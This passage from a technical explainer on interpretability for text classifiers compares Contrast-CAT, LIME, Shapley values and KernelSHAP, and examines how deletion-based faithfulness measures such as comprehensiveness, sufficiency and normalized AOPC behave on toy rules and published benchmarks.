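| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Contrast-CAT led raw attention by 0.27 to 0.40 and rollout by 0.33 to 0.41. Rollout did worse than the raw weights on three of the four datasets, so tracing the weights through all layers did not help here. The gap was wider on Llama-2, a larger model that generates text, where raw attention scored between 0.095 and 0.244 and Contrast-CAT between 0.554 and 0.727. Rollout had exactly the same figures as raw attention on Llama-2, which is odd for two different calculations and makes that comparison less reliable.

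Han and colleagues also computed each method's scores for two labels and compared the resulting word rankings. For raw attention and rollout, the correlation was 1.00 on BERT, because attention weights don't depend on the label being explained. The highlights would be the same for either label, so they can't show why a review was classified as positive rather than negative. For Contrast-CAT, the correlation was below 0.05.

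Contrast-CAT's lead over the other activation methods is less convincing. Its last step selects sets of scores by removing their top tokens, and the evaluation then removes top tokens again from the same text, using the same classifier. Averaged over the four datasets, Contrast-CAT scored 0.556 without this step and 0.696 with it. TIS averaged 0.534, so about six-sevenths of the lead over TIS comes from the selection. A user may well want the selected scores, since the step needs no correct labels, but TIS might also improve if it selected from 30 candidates. Even without the selection, Contrast-CAT scored higher than raw attention, which averaged 0.389, and rollout, which averaged 0.319.

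## Fitting a linear model around one text with LIME and Shapley values

Contrast-CAT and the gradient methods need access to the model's internals. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the classifier's outputs, as leave-one-out does, but it removes many words at once, in thousands of random combinations, and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model is a local surrogate, meaning that it has to match the classifier only on altered copies of one text. Its coefficients are the word importance scores.

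### How LIME scores a text

Ribeiro and colleagues designed the method for any kind of input. For text, it works as follows:

1. List the d distinct words of the text. Describe each altered copy by d numbers, where z_j is 1 if word j is still present and 0 if it is not.
2. Make n altered copies. For each one, draw a random number between 1 and d and remove that many randomly chosen words.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label to be explained.
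4. Give each copy a weight π, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original text.
5. Select the K words to report, and fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities.
6. Read off the coefficients.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ_i π_i × [f(x_i) − (w_0 + w_1 z_i1 + … + w_d z_id)]²

where f(x_i) is the recorded probability for copy i and w_j is the score of word j. Words that step 5 leaves out have a coefficient of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of words because nobody can take in hundreds of coefficients. They select the words with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. According to its documentation, the reference implementation of LIME selects them differently by default. For up to six words, it adds them to the model one at a time. For more, it fits all the words once and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

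*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) lists the other defaults of the reference implementation. The implementation makes 5,000 copies, measures closeness by cosine distance with a kernel width of 0.25, and fits the model by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The penalty hardly matters for texts with a few dozen distinct words. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the same software, reports ten words by default.

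The kernel width determines how fast the weights fall as words disappear. If a copy keeps a share t of the distinct words, its cosine distance is 1 − √t and its weight is

π = exp[−(1 − √t)² / (2 × 0.25²)]

| Share of words removed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

LIME still gives a copy of the text with half its words removed about half as much weight as a nearly intact copy, so the fit is less local than the method's name suggests.

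The width is easy to set wrongly. The code multiplies the distance by 100, so the default for text appears as 25, while the image explainer in the same package has a default of 0.25. Entering 0.25 for a 20-word text gives every altered copy a weight of practically zero. The weights also depend on the distance measure. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a review of LIME variants, gives a formula with Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the number of missing words. With that formula and a width of 0.25, a copy that lacks one word has a weight of about 0.0000001.

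Other libraries implement LIME with different settings. Interpreto makes only 100 copies by default, alters each word with a probability of 0.5, and explains the logit instead of the probability. A report of LIME scores should therefore state the library and settings used.

### How the neighbourhood changes the scores

The toy classifiers show how much the coefficients depend on the choice of copies. To keep the calculation short, suppose each word stays in a copy with probability p, independently of the other, and all copies have the same weight. With many copies, a word's coefficient is then the average output on copies with the word minus the average output on copies without it.

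Under the either-word rule, the output is always 1 when "gripping" is present. When "gripping" is absent, the output is 1 only if "moving" is present, so the average is p. The coefficient of "gripping" is therefore 1 − p, and "moving" has the same coefficient. Under the negation rule, the average output is p with "not" and −p without it, so the coefficient of "not" is 2p. With "bad" present, the output is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so the average is 2p − 1. Without "bad", the average is 0, so the coefficient of "bad" is 2p − 1.

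| Word | Coefficient | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gripping" | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "moving" | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "not" | 2p | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| "bad" | 2p − 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores as p approaches 1, because nearly all the altered copies then lack just one word. As p approaches 0, they approach the effect of adding a word to an empty text, which is 1 for "gripping" and "moving", 0 for "not" and −1 for "bad". "Bad" therefore counts as negative when p is below 0.5 and positive when p is above it. These differences are not due to sampling error, since each coefficient is the best possible one for its neighbourhood.

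The coefficients depend on p only because a linear model can't represent the interaction between the two words. If the model had a third feature for the pair "not bad", it would fit the negation rule exactly for any p between 0 and 1, with coefficients of 0 for "not", −1 for "bad" and 2 for the pair. ELI5's *TextExplainer*, another implementation of LIME, includes pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words by default.

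### What Mardaoui and Garreau proved

Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and worked out those values, which depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. They left out step 5's selection of words but otherwise analysed the default implementation. The number of copies that guarantees scores close to these values grows with d⁹ × e^(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width, the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹, so the theorem guarantees nothing about 5,000 copies. In their experiments, LIME did much better than this bound suggests. Over 100 runs on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the scores at default settings agreed well with the predicted values.

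The predicted scores are sensible for simple rules. If the classifier only checks whether one particular word is present, that word scores 1 and all others score 0. If it checks whether q particular words are all present, each of them scores approximately

6 / [(q + 1)(q + 2)]

in a long text with a very wide kernel, and the remaining words score close to zero. This gives 0.5 for each of two words and 0.3 for each of three. The scores for a sum of two classifiers are the sums of their scores, so more complicated rules can be built up from these. One of their examples returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". As a formula, this is F + AE − FAE, with one letter for each word. "Food" therefore scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two score 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each.

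The same calculation gives the toy classifiers' scores in the p = 0.5 column. At the default width, copies with more words get more weight, and for a long text Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas then give nearly the same scores as p = 0.63. "Gripping" and "moving" score about 0.37 each, "not" scores 1.27 and "bad" scores 0.27. A user with the default settings would therefore see "bad" highlighted as mildly positive.

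They also studied linear classifiers that use TF-IDF values, which are higher for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. LIME's score for a word is then about 1.36 times its TF-IDF value times its coefficient in the classifier. The factor exceeds 1 because the classifier rescales each text's vector of TF-IDF values to a fixed length, so removing some words increases the values of the rest. LIME still ranks the words correctly because the factor is the same for every word.

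These results show that LIME can recover the important words when the classifier is simple enough to check, but they don't extend to transformers. The closest result for text is Lopardo and colleagues' formula for a single attention layer.

Mardaoui and Garreau are more critical of the kernel width. They know of no principled way to choose it and call the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The toy phrase "not bad" shows how this can happen without any noise. Users can check for sign changes by repeating the calculation at half and double the default width (12.5 and 50 in the code). If a word's score changes sign, the word should not be highlighted as evidence for or against the label.

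### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the choice of a width by averaging over neighbourhoods of every size. Shapley proposed them in 1953 for games with several players, where they divide what a group earns among its members. In a text, the words are the players and the classifier's output is what they earn. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) defines a word's score as its average contribution over all orders in which the words could be added:

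φ_i = (1 / d!) × Σ [f(words before i, plus i) − f(words before i)]

The sum runs over all d! orders, and d here counts every word of the text. For two words there are only two orders:

| Order of adding | First word adds | Second word adds |
|---|---|---|
| "gripping", then "moving" | 1 | 0 |
| "moving", then "gripping" | 1 | 0 |
| "not", then "bad" | 0 | 1 |
| "bad", then "not" | −1 | 2 |

"Gripping" and "moving" each add 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each scores 0.5. "Not" adds 0 or 2, which averages 1, and "bad" adds 1 or −1, which averages 0. Integrated gradients gave the same scores from an all-absent reference because both rules are sums of products of word variables, and Shapley values and integrated gradients always agree for such functions. A neural network's output isn't normally such a sum when its embeddings fade gradually, so the two methods can differ.

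Like integrated gradients, Shapley values have the completeness property, because the contributions in every order add up to the total change in the output. LIME scores don't always add up to this total. In the "food" example, the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which sum to 1, while the LIME scores sum to 1.1.

Even with completeness, we still have to define what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing absent words with reference values and averaging the output over plausible replacements, given the remaining words. The two definitions agree only if the words occur independently of one another. Suppose that a classifier returns 1 if "Francisco" is present and ignores "San". Under the first definition, "San" scores 0. Under the second, the presence of "San" makes "Francisco" likely. If the average output is 0 with neither word known and 0.8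 with only "San" known, "San" adds 0.8 when it is added first and 0 when it is added after "Francisco". Its score is the average, 0.4, although the classifier never uses it. This score could be useful to someone studying the data, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which words the classifier uses.

### Estimating Shapley values by regression

A text of 20 words has about a million subsets of words and more than 10¹⁸ orders. The older way to estimate Shapley values is to average over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP, which instead fits a linear model as LIME does but replaces the cosine weights with others. For a text with M words and a copy that keeps k of them, the weight, as *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives it, is proportional to

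(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of M. For M = 20, a copy with 1 or 19 words has a weight of 0.05, while a copy with 10 words has a weight of about 0.000001. There are 184,756 copies with 10 words, but even all of them together have less than a fifth of the weight of the 20 copies with 19 words. The formula divides by zero for the empty text and the full one, which means that the linear model has to match the classifier exactly on both.

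With two words, the regression is short enough to do by hand. For "not bad", matching the empty text sets the constant to 0, and matching the full text requires w_not + w_bad = 1. The copies with one word have equal weights and outputs of 0 and −1, so the remaining error is

(0 − w_not)² + (−1 − w_bad)² = w_not² + (w_not − 2)²

This is smallest at w_not = 1, which leaves 0 for "bad". These are the same scores as the average over orders. For a longer text, the regression gives the exact Shapley values if it uses all copies, and an estimate if it uses a sample. Lundberg and Lee report that the regression needs fewer runs of the classifier than averaging over orders to reach similar accuracy. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* shows this advantage on two decision trees, one that uses all 10 of its inputs and one that uses only 3 of its 100.

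KernelSHAP is easier to report than LIME because it has no kernel width to choose. But its weights follow from the convention of averaging a word's effect over all orders in which the words could be added. Someone who wants to know how cutting one word from the full text would change the classifier's output has no reason to include copies with only one word left.

### Different scores from repeated runs

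LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random copies, so a second run on the same text gives different scores. In the negation rule, with p = 0.5 and equal weights, the exact score of "bad" is 0, and the standard deviation between runs with n copies is about 1/√n. That is 0.014 for 5,000 copies but 0.1 for 100 copies, so with 100 copies "bad" would score above 0.1 or below −0.1 in about a third of the runs. A real text has many more interacting words, and the effects that the linear model can't explain add to the noise.

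Ribeiro and colleagues argued that weighting the copies by closeness makes LIME fairly robust to such noise. The weights can also make the noise worse, because copies with little weight contribute little information. At a width of 0.1, a copy that has lost half of its words has a weight of only 0.01, so much of the sample is wasted. A narrower kernel needs more copies to reach the same precision.

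To check how much the scores vary by chance, researchers can rerun the method on the same text with perhaps ten random seeds and report the range of each word's score. The software lets users fix the seed, which makes a published result reproducible but also hides this variation. If two words' ranges overlap, their relative ranking means little. Using more perturbed copies of the text will narrow the ranges but won't correct a poor choice of kernel width.

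Several studies measure a different kind of stability: whether the top-scored words stay the same when a few words of the text change but the predicted label does not. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) looks for the fewest changes that substantially alter a LIME explanation. In a short text about dogs, LIME gave "dogs" a score of 2.60, "balls" 2.10 and "tennis" 0.04. Changing "play tennis" to "toy tennis" moved "tennis" from seventh place to first, with a score of 3.04.

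How unstable LIME looks in such tests depends heavily on how one compares the lists. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, tried nine similarity measures on a DistilBERT classifier for tweets and another for descriptions of medical symptoms. For each measure, they searched for word changes that would bring the similarity of the lists down to a threshold. These are the shares of texts for which they succeeded at a threshold of 50%:

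| Similarity measure | Tweets | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard (shared words) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Jaccard weighted by score | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The same method can appear completely unstable or almost perfectly stable, depending on the measure. In Burger and colleagues' formula, the Kendall measure counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. If one new word enters at the top and pushes all the others down one place, no position matches. They attribute the near-perfect success rate under this measure mostly to LIME's sampling noise and little to the changed words. They generally prefer rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, top two, top three words and so on, and gives more weight to the top. They also propose counting a synonym as a partial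 match, so that replacing "vomit" with "puked" doesn't count as losing a word from the list.

Even with a good measure, a changed list doesn't prove that LIME failed. The classifier may have reached the same label for both texts in different ways, in which case a faithful score should change too. "Toy tennis" is an odd phrase, and the classifier may have relied more on "tennis" after the change. Comparing several runs on the unchanged text shows how much of the difference is noise, but it doesn't separate changes in how the classifier reached the label from LIME's errors.

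### When the linear model fits badly

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating how well the linear model matches the classifier on the altered copies and showing this to the user. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the linear model explains. LIME's software returns it along with the scores, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. A perfect fit has an R² of 1. These are the values for the toy classifiers:

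| Rule | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Either-word rule | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Negation rule | 0.50 | 0.92 |

A narrower neighbourhood improves the fit for the negation rule but worsens it for the either-word rule. At p = 0.9, 99% of the copies have an output of 1, and the rest have lost both words. A linear model can't capture an effect that appears only when both words are gone. A low R² together with small scores is therefore a reason to try removing words in pairs or groups.

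ELI5's tutorial gives good examples of what the fit can and can't reveal by explaining why several classifiers label a message about kidney stones as medical. One is an artificial classifier that labels a text as medical if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The tutorial measures the fit on separate copies of the message by how often the surrogate and the classifier give the same label, and by the divergence between their probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect match. Both measures give more weight to copies closer to the original message.

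| Classifier | Surrogate's features | Same label | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary topic classifier | Words and pairs | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| "Medication" or odd length | Words and pairs | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| "Medication" or odd length | Words, pairs and odd/even length | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Character sequences | Words and pairs | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Character sequences | Characters, 5,000 copies | 0.56 | 0.22 |
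| Character sequences | Characters, 50,000 copies | 0.86 | 0.06 |

In the second row, the surrogate found "medication" but missed the length, and the poor fit was a sign of this. The fourth row is more worrying because the surrogate uses whole words and the classifier uses sequences of four or five characters, yet the surrogate matched the classifier's probabilities as well as in the first row. Its scores may be quite accurate about what happens when whole words are removed. But no copy contained half a word, so the scores can't reveal that only the first part of "medication" matters, which the character-based surrogate did detect.

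A good fit can also mean that the copies were too easy for the surrogate to match. When the tutorial changed at most three characters per copy, the surrogate chose the same label as the classifier in 99.9% of cases, but the divergence rose to 0.71. The classifier still labelled almost every copy as medical, so the surrogate could match it by always choosing that label. According to ELI5, a similarity measure that gives most copies very little weight can have the same effect, because the remaining neighbourhood is too small to be interesting. Reports of R² and the share of matching labels should therefore include the range of the classifier's outputs on the copies.

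### Unnatural copies and repeated words

Removing random words produces texts that nobody would write. The first altered copy in ELI5's tutorial begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". Under LIME's default sampling, the average copy is missing about half of the original's distinct words, so most of the texts the classifier scores are unlike those it was trained on.

Harbecke and Alt's thought experiment about ungrammatical sentences applies here too. If a classifier tends to label fragments as negative, even "the" and "of" will get small positive scores in a positive review. A good fit doesn't rule this out, since a linear model can represent an output that rises with each added word. It helps to read some of the copies, look at the classifier's outputs on the shortest ones, and repeat the calculation, replacing words with a mask token instead of deleting them. If filler words have the same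 sign both ways, the classifier's treatment of fragments is a likely cause.

The reference implementation also removes all occurrences of a word together, so a word that appears ten times gets a single score. In "a great cast and a great disappointment", one "great" could raise the output by 0.4 and the other could lower it by 0.4. If these effects are additive, their joint score is 0, the same as for a word with no effect.

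Scoring each occurrence separately solves this but can understate the importance of a repeated word. Suppose a review contains "gripping" twice and the classifier returns 1 if at least one occurrence remains. "Gripping" scores 1 as a single feature, but as two features, the occurrences behave like the two words of the either-word rule, so each scores only 0.1 at p = 0.9. DIANNA scores occurrences separately by default. ELI5 offers this as an option, with a warning that it can make the scores noisier and require more copies. Computing both versions is best for a text with repeated words.

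### Attempts to improve LIME

Knab and colleagues sort the problems that LIME variants address into five kinds: copies that don't represent the classifier's behaviour near the text, poor fit, explanations that users can't interpret well, instability and slow computation. They point out that fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, using more copies improves stability but takes longer.

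Some variants change how the method chooses copies. GLIME draws more copies close to the original instead of drawing them widely and giving the distant ones little weight. DLIME replaces random copies with real training examples, which it selects by clustering and nearest neighbours. This removes random variation between runs, but the scores still depend on which examples count as near.

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, argue that sampling around the input is the wrong approach when the input is far from the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. All the copies may then have the same label and contain little information about what would change it. Their method looks for the boundary directly:

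1. Add small random noise to the input to create 150 neighbours.
2. Change each neighbour as little as possible until the classifier's label flips.
3. Change the result as little as possible until the label flips back.
4. Fit a linear classifier to these pairs, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

They tested four versions of ABLE, which differ in how they search for the changes, on six datasets with three neural networks each. They measured fit by R², and stability by how many of the top five features two explanations shared after a small change to the input. These are the averages, with ABLE's figures taken from its best version on each measure:

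| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| ABLE | 0.906 | 0.932 |

Khadka and colleagues measured each method's fit on copies from that method's own neighbourhood, so some of ABLE's large advantage in R² may come from an easier test. ABLE used a small radius of 0.2, and a curved function is closer to a straight line over a short distance. The radius probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because widening it to 1 lowered ABLE's average fit only from 0.908 to 0.890. Testing all the methods on the same copies would settle this. ABLE's gain in stability is much smaller, and GLIME achieves almost half of it.

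All six datasets are tables of numbers and categories, such as loan records and medical measurements, and Khadka and colleagues leave text to future work. ABLE needs small continuous changes to the input, which words don't allow. Noisy embeddings would not correspond to any words, and swapping real words until the label flips could change the meaning of the text. ABLE's results are no evidence that it would score words better than LIME until somebody tests a version for text.

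## Testing scores by deleting the top-ranked words

LIME, leave-one-out and integrated gradients often highlight different words in the same sentence, and there are no known correct scores to compare them with. Most researchers therefore check the scores by deleting words. If the scores are right, deleting the top-scored words should change the classifier's output a lot, and deleting the others should hardly change it. Enguehard used this method to test reference inputs, and Han and colleagues used it to test Contrast-CAT.

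### From a ranking to a single number

The standard procedure is short:

1. Score every word of a text and rank the words from highest to lowest.
2. Delete the top k words, or delete everything except the top k words.
3. Run the classifier on what remains and record how far its confidence in the original label has fallen.
4. Repeat this for several values of k and average the results.
5. Average over many texts.
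6. Do the same with random rankings.

The comparison with random rankings matters because deleting half of a review usually lowers the classifier's confidence, whichever half is deleted. A drop of 0.4 is evidence for a scoring method only if random rankings produce a smaller drop.

The two most common measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations. With f(y|x) as the confidence in the predicted label y, they are

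comprehensiveness = f(y|x) − f(y|x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(y|x) − f(y|top words only)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the classifier needed the top words. Sufficiency is confusingly named, since a low value is good and means the top words alone preserve the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim these were the best possible measures, and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

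It is common to average both measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. For a 20-word sentence, 1% is a fifth of a word, so the result also depends on how the software rounds. The alternative is to delete one word at a time until none are left. The average drop is then the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define for a text of N words as

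AOPC = (1/N) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i words of the ranking)]

where i runs from 1 to N. Deleting the highest-scored words first gives comprehensiveness. Deleting the lowest-scored words first gives sufficiency, because the top words are then the last to go. Two papers can thus report different values of "sufficiency" for the same scores, since one averages over short extracts and the other over every length from almost the full text to nothing.

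For the toy phrase "not bad", the output is +1. Deleting "not" changes it to −1, and then deleting "bad" changes it to 0, so the drops from +1 are 2 and 1 and the AOPC is 1.5. Deleting "bad" first gives two drops of 1 and an AOPC of 1. Any method that ranks "not" above "bad" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 1.5. Leave-one-out (scores of 2 for "not" and 1 for "bad"), integrated gradients from an all-absent reference (1 and 0) and LIME at its default settings (1.27 and 0.27) all rank the words this way. Only integrated gradients gives "bad" a score of zero, but the test can't detect this difference because it uses only the order of the words.

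Decision-flip measures use the predicted label instead of the confidence. The usual one deletes words from the top of the ranking and records the fraction of the text deleted when the label changes, or 1 if it never changes. A lower fraction is better. Serrano and Smith used much the same test on attention weights. A cruder version deletes only the top word and checks whether the label changes.

### When the measures disagree

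Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an example in which the choice of measure reverses the result. A convolutional network classified the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", and they ranked four scoring methods from best (1) to worst (4):

| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by words deleted until the label flips |
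|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

Sufficiency and decision flip can disagree about which method is better without either measure being wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a review as positive if it contains "superb", or if it contains both "never" and "boring". One method ranks the words of a review as "superb", "film", "never", "boring", and another as "never", "superb", "boring", "film". The first method is better by sufficiency, because "superb" alone preserves the label and "never" alone does not. The second is better by decision flip, because deleting its top two words changes the label, while the first method's ranking requires three deletions. The results differ because sufficiency tests whether the top words are enough to preserve the label, while decision flip counts how many of them must be deleted before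 the remaining words no longer preserve it.

To choose between the measures, Chan and colleagues asked how often each one prefers a real method to random numbers. They call this share diagnosticity. For every combination of three datasets and two classifiers, they drew 8,000 pairs. Each pair contained the scores of a real method (LIME, leave-one-out, gradients or integrated gradients) and random scores for the same text. These are the averages over the datasets:

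| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does deleting the top word flip the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Words deleted until the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Correlation with single deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |

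Correlation compares each word's score with the confidence that remains when that word alone is missing. Monotonicity compares the scores with the confidence as words disappear one after another. The 8.1% in the first row is low because deleting one word rarely flips the label, so most pairs ended in a tie, which counts as a failure, rather than in a win for the random numbers. With the other flip measure, the label may never flip, however good the ranking is, if the classifier gives an empty text the same label as the full one.

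Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were the most diagnostic on average and need only five runs per text. That is reasonable advice for choosing among these six, but even comprehensiveness failed to rank the real method higher in almost a quarter of the pairs. It is therefore a poor way to judge a single highlighted sentence, although averages over thousands of texts can still be informative. The comparison also assumes that the real methods are more faithful than random numbers. Two of them, LIME and leave-one-out, work by removing words, which gives removal-based measures an advantage in telling them from random scores.

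### A broad comparison from 2020

Early studies tended to test one kind of scoring method or one kind of classifier. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested several of each in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT on natural language inference, film reviews and tweets, with five random seeds for each combination. They then compared gradient methods, leave-one-out, LIME and an estimate of Shapley values.

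Their deletion test replaced 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens with a mask token, highest scores first. It recorded the loss in the classifier's performance at each step and summarised the curve by the area under it. Four other tests checked whether the scores agreed with human highlights, whether they could predict the classifier's confidence, and whether similar models and similar texts received similar scores. The table gives the average over all five tests for BERT, rescaled so that higher is better:

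| Method | Inference | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| Leave-one-out (zeros) | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Shapley estimate | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |

A gradient method had the best average in seven of the nine combinations of classifier and task, and LIME had the best in the other two. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods perform best overall, and they report that these methods also perform best on the deletion test alone.

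The last two rows complicate this conclusion. Both methods multiply each entry of the embedding by the matching entry of the gradient, but one averages the products and the other takes their norm. Positive and negative products can cancel in the average but not in the norm, which discards their signs. Atanasova and colleagues suggest instead that averaging smooths out the differences between words. But the average is the dot product divided by the number of entries in the embedding, and dividing every score by the same number can't change a ranking. The study therefore supports an unsigned variant of gradient × input and is evidence against the signed version, which approximates the effect of removing a word.

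The film review column also calls for some caution, because random numbers scored 0.517 there, higher than leave-one-out or the Shapley estimate, and the test set contained only 199 reviews. An average over five tests can't separate a method's faithfulness from the other four properties.

### Why the same value can be good for one model and bad for another

Suppose a review contains "gripping" and "moving", and delete first one of them and then the other. The table shows how far the output falls under the either-word rule, under an additive rule with output (g + m)/2, and under a rule with output gm that needs both words:

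| Rule | Drop after one word | Drop after both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both words needed | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The two words play the same role in each rule, so the order of deletion makes no difference, and a perfect ranking gets the same value as a random one. The averages differ only because the rules differ, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that the scores for the third rule are twice as faithful as those for the first.

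Edin and colleagues show that the problem remains even when the ranking matters. A linear model with four words weighted 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 under the correct ranking. With weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the correct ranking gives 0.90 because the model depends on fewer words. The same happens in neural networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest value any ranking could reach was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a value of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared such values across models, and they argue that the studies' conclusions may be wrong.

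Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve for the same model and text, and to rescale:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For "not bad", the limits are 1 and 1.5, so ranking "not" first gives 1 and ranking "bad" first gives 0. For the three rules in the table, the two limits are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero. This undefined result is correct because there is nothing to measure in those cases.

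Finding the limits requires searching through the orders in which words can be deleted. Twelve words have about 479 million orders, although only 4,096 subsets of the words can remain. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the B most promising beginnings at each step. For a text of N words, it needs about B × N² runs of the classifier, compared with N for the plain AOPC. With B = 5, a 100-word text took about a minute for BERT on a fast graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. A beam of 5 was enough on most of their datasets, but AG News needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in AG News matter only when they are deleted together, which a narrow search easily misses.

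They tested eight scoring methods on twelve models. Normalizing often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful scores, but it hardly changed which method appeared best within a model. On long Yelp reviews, the Kendall correlation between the sufficiency rankings before and after normalizing was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. On AG News, the correlation between the comprehensiveness rankings was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. The order of methods can shift slightly because each text is normalized by its own limits, which changes how much it counts in the average.

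Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalizing whenever a comparison involves more than one model, even if the models differ only in their random seed. Unnormalized values are good enough for comparing methods on one model. By this standard, Han and colleagues' results can show that Contrast-CAT beat raw attention on BERT and on Llama-2, but the wider gap on Llama-2 may only mean that its outputs allow a larger score difference between a good ranking and a bad one.

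### Grading removal with removal

A more basic objection, which normalizing doesn't address, is that deletion tests favour methods that resemble them, most clearly leave-one-out. If the test removes words in the same way as leave-one-out, no other method can beat it at k = 1, because its top word is by definition the one whose removal lowers confidence the most. The correlation measure that Chan and colleagues tested compares each score with the confidence after a single deletion. Leave-one-out computes its scores from exactly those confidences, so it gets a perfect 1 on every classifier.

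A search can extend this advantage to any number of words. The beam search for the highest AOPC does this by trying many deletions, keeping those that lower confidence the most, and ranking the words accordingly. If someone presented its output as a new scoring method, that method would have a normalized comprehensiveness of 1 by construction. Edin and colleagues mention the known criticism that deletion tests may measure how similar two methods are instead of how faithful either one is.

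In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to produce scores that do well on such tests. The network learns from other methods' scores, but only those that do well on ten faithfulness measures. Training also directly rewards scores that match the effects of removal. Guo and colleagues report that DeepFaith has the best overall result on those ten measures across 12 tasks with images, text and tables. This shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence of anything more because they used the same measures to select the training examples.

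They also offer a proof that one set of scores is optimal for all ten measures, and suggest that it could replace the missing answer key. The proof relies on scores for which removing a group of words with a higher total always changes the output at least as much as removing a group with a lower total. No such scores exist for the negation rule. Removing "not" changes the output by 2 and removing both words changes it by only 1, but the pair's total can't be lower than the score of "not" alone, because the scores can't be negative.

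Deletion tests are appropriate when importance means how much a word contributed compared with its absence. If someone wants to know which words to cut so that a filter stops blocking a message, a search that finds those words has answered the question, and its high comprehensiveness is a valid measure of its success. That result doesn't show that the same words would suffice on their own, or that the classifier relies on them in other texts. It is also weak evidence about other kinds of removal, as the conflicting tests of averaging over BERT's replacements showed. Comparisons of methods should therefore include a kind of removal that none of the methods used to compute its scores.

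### Soft deletion

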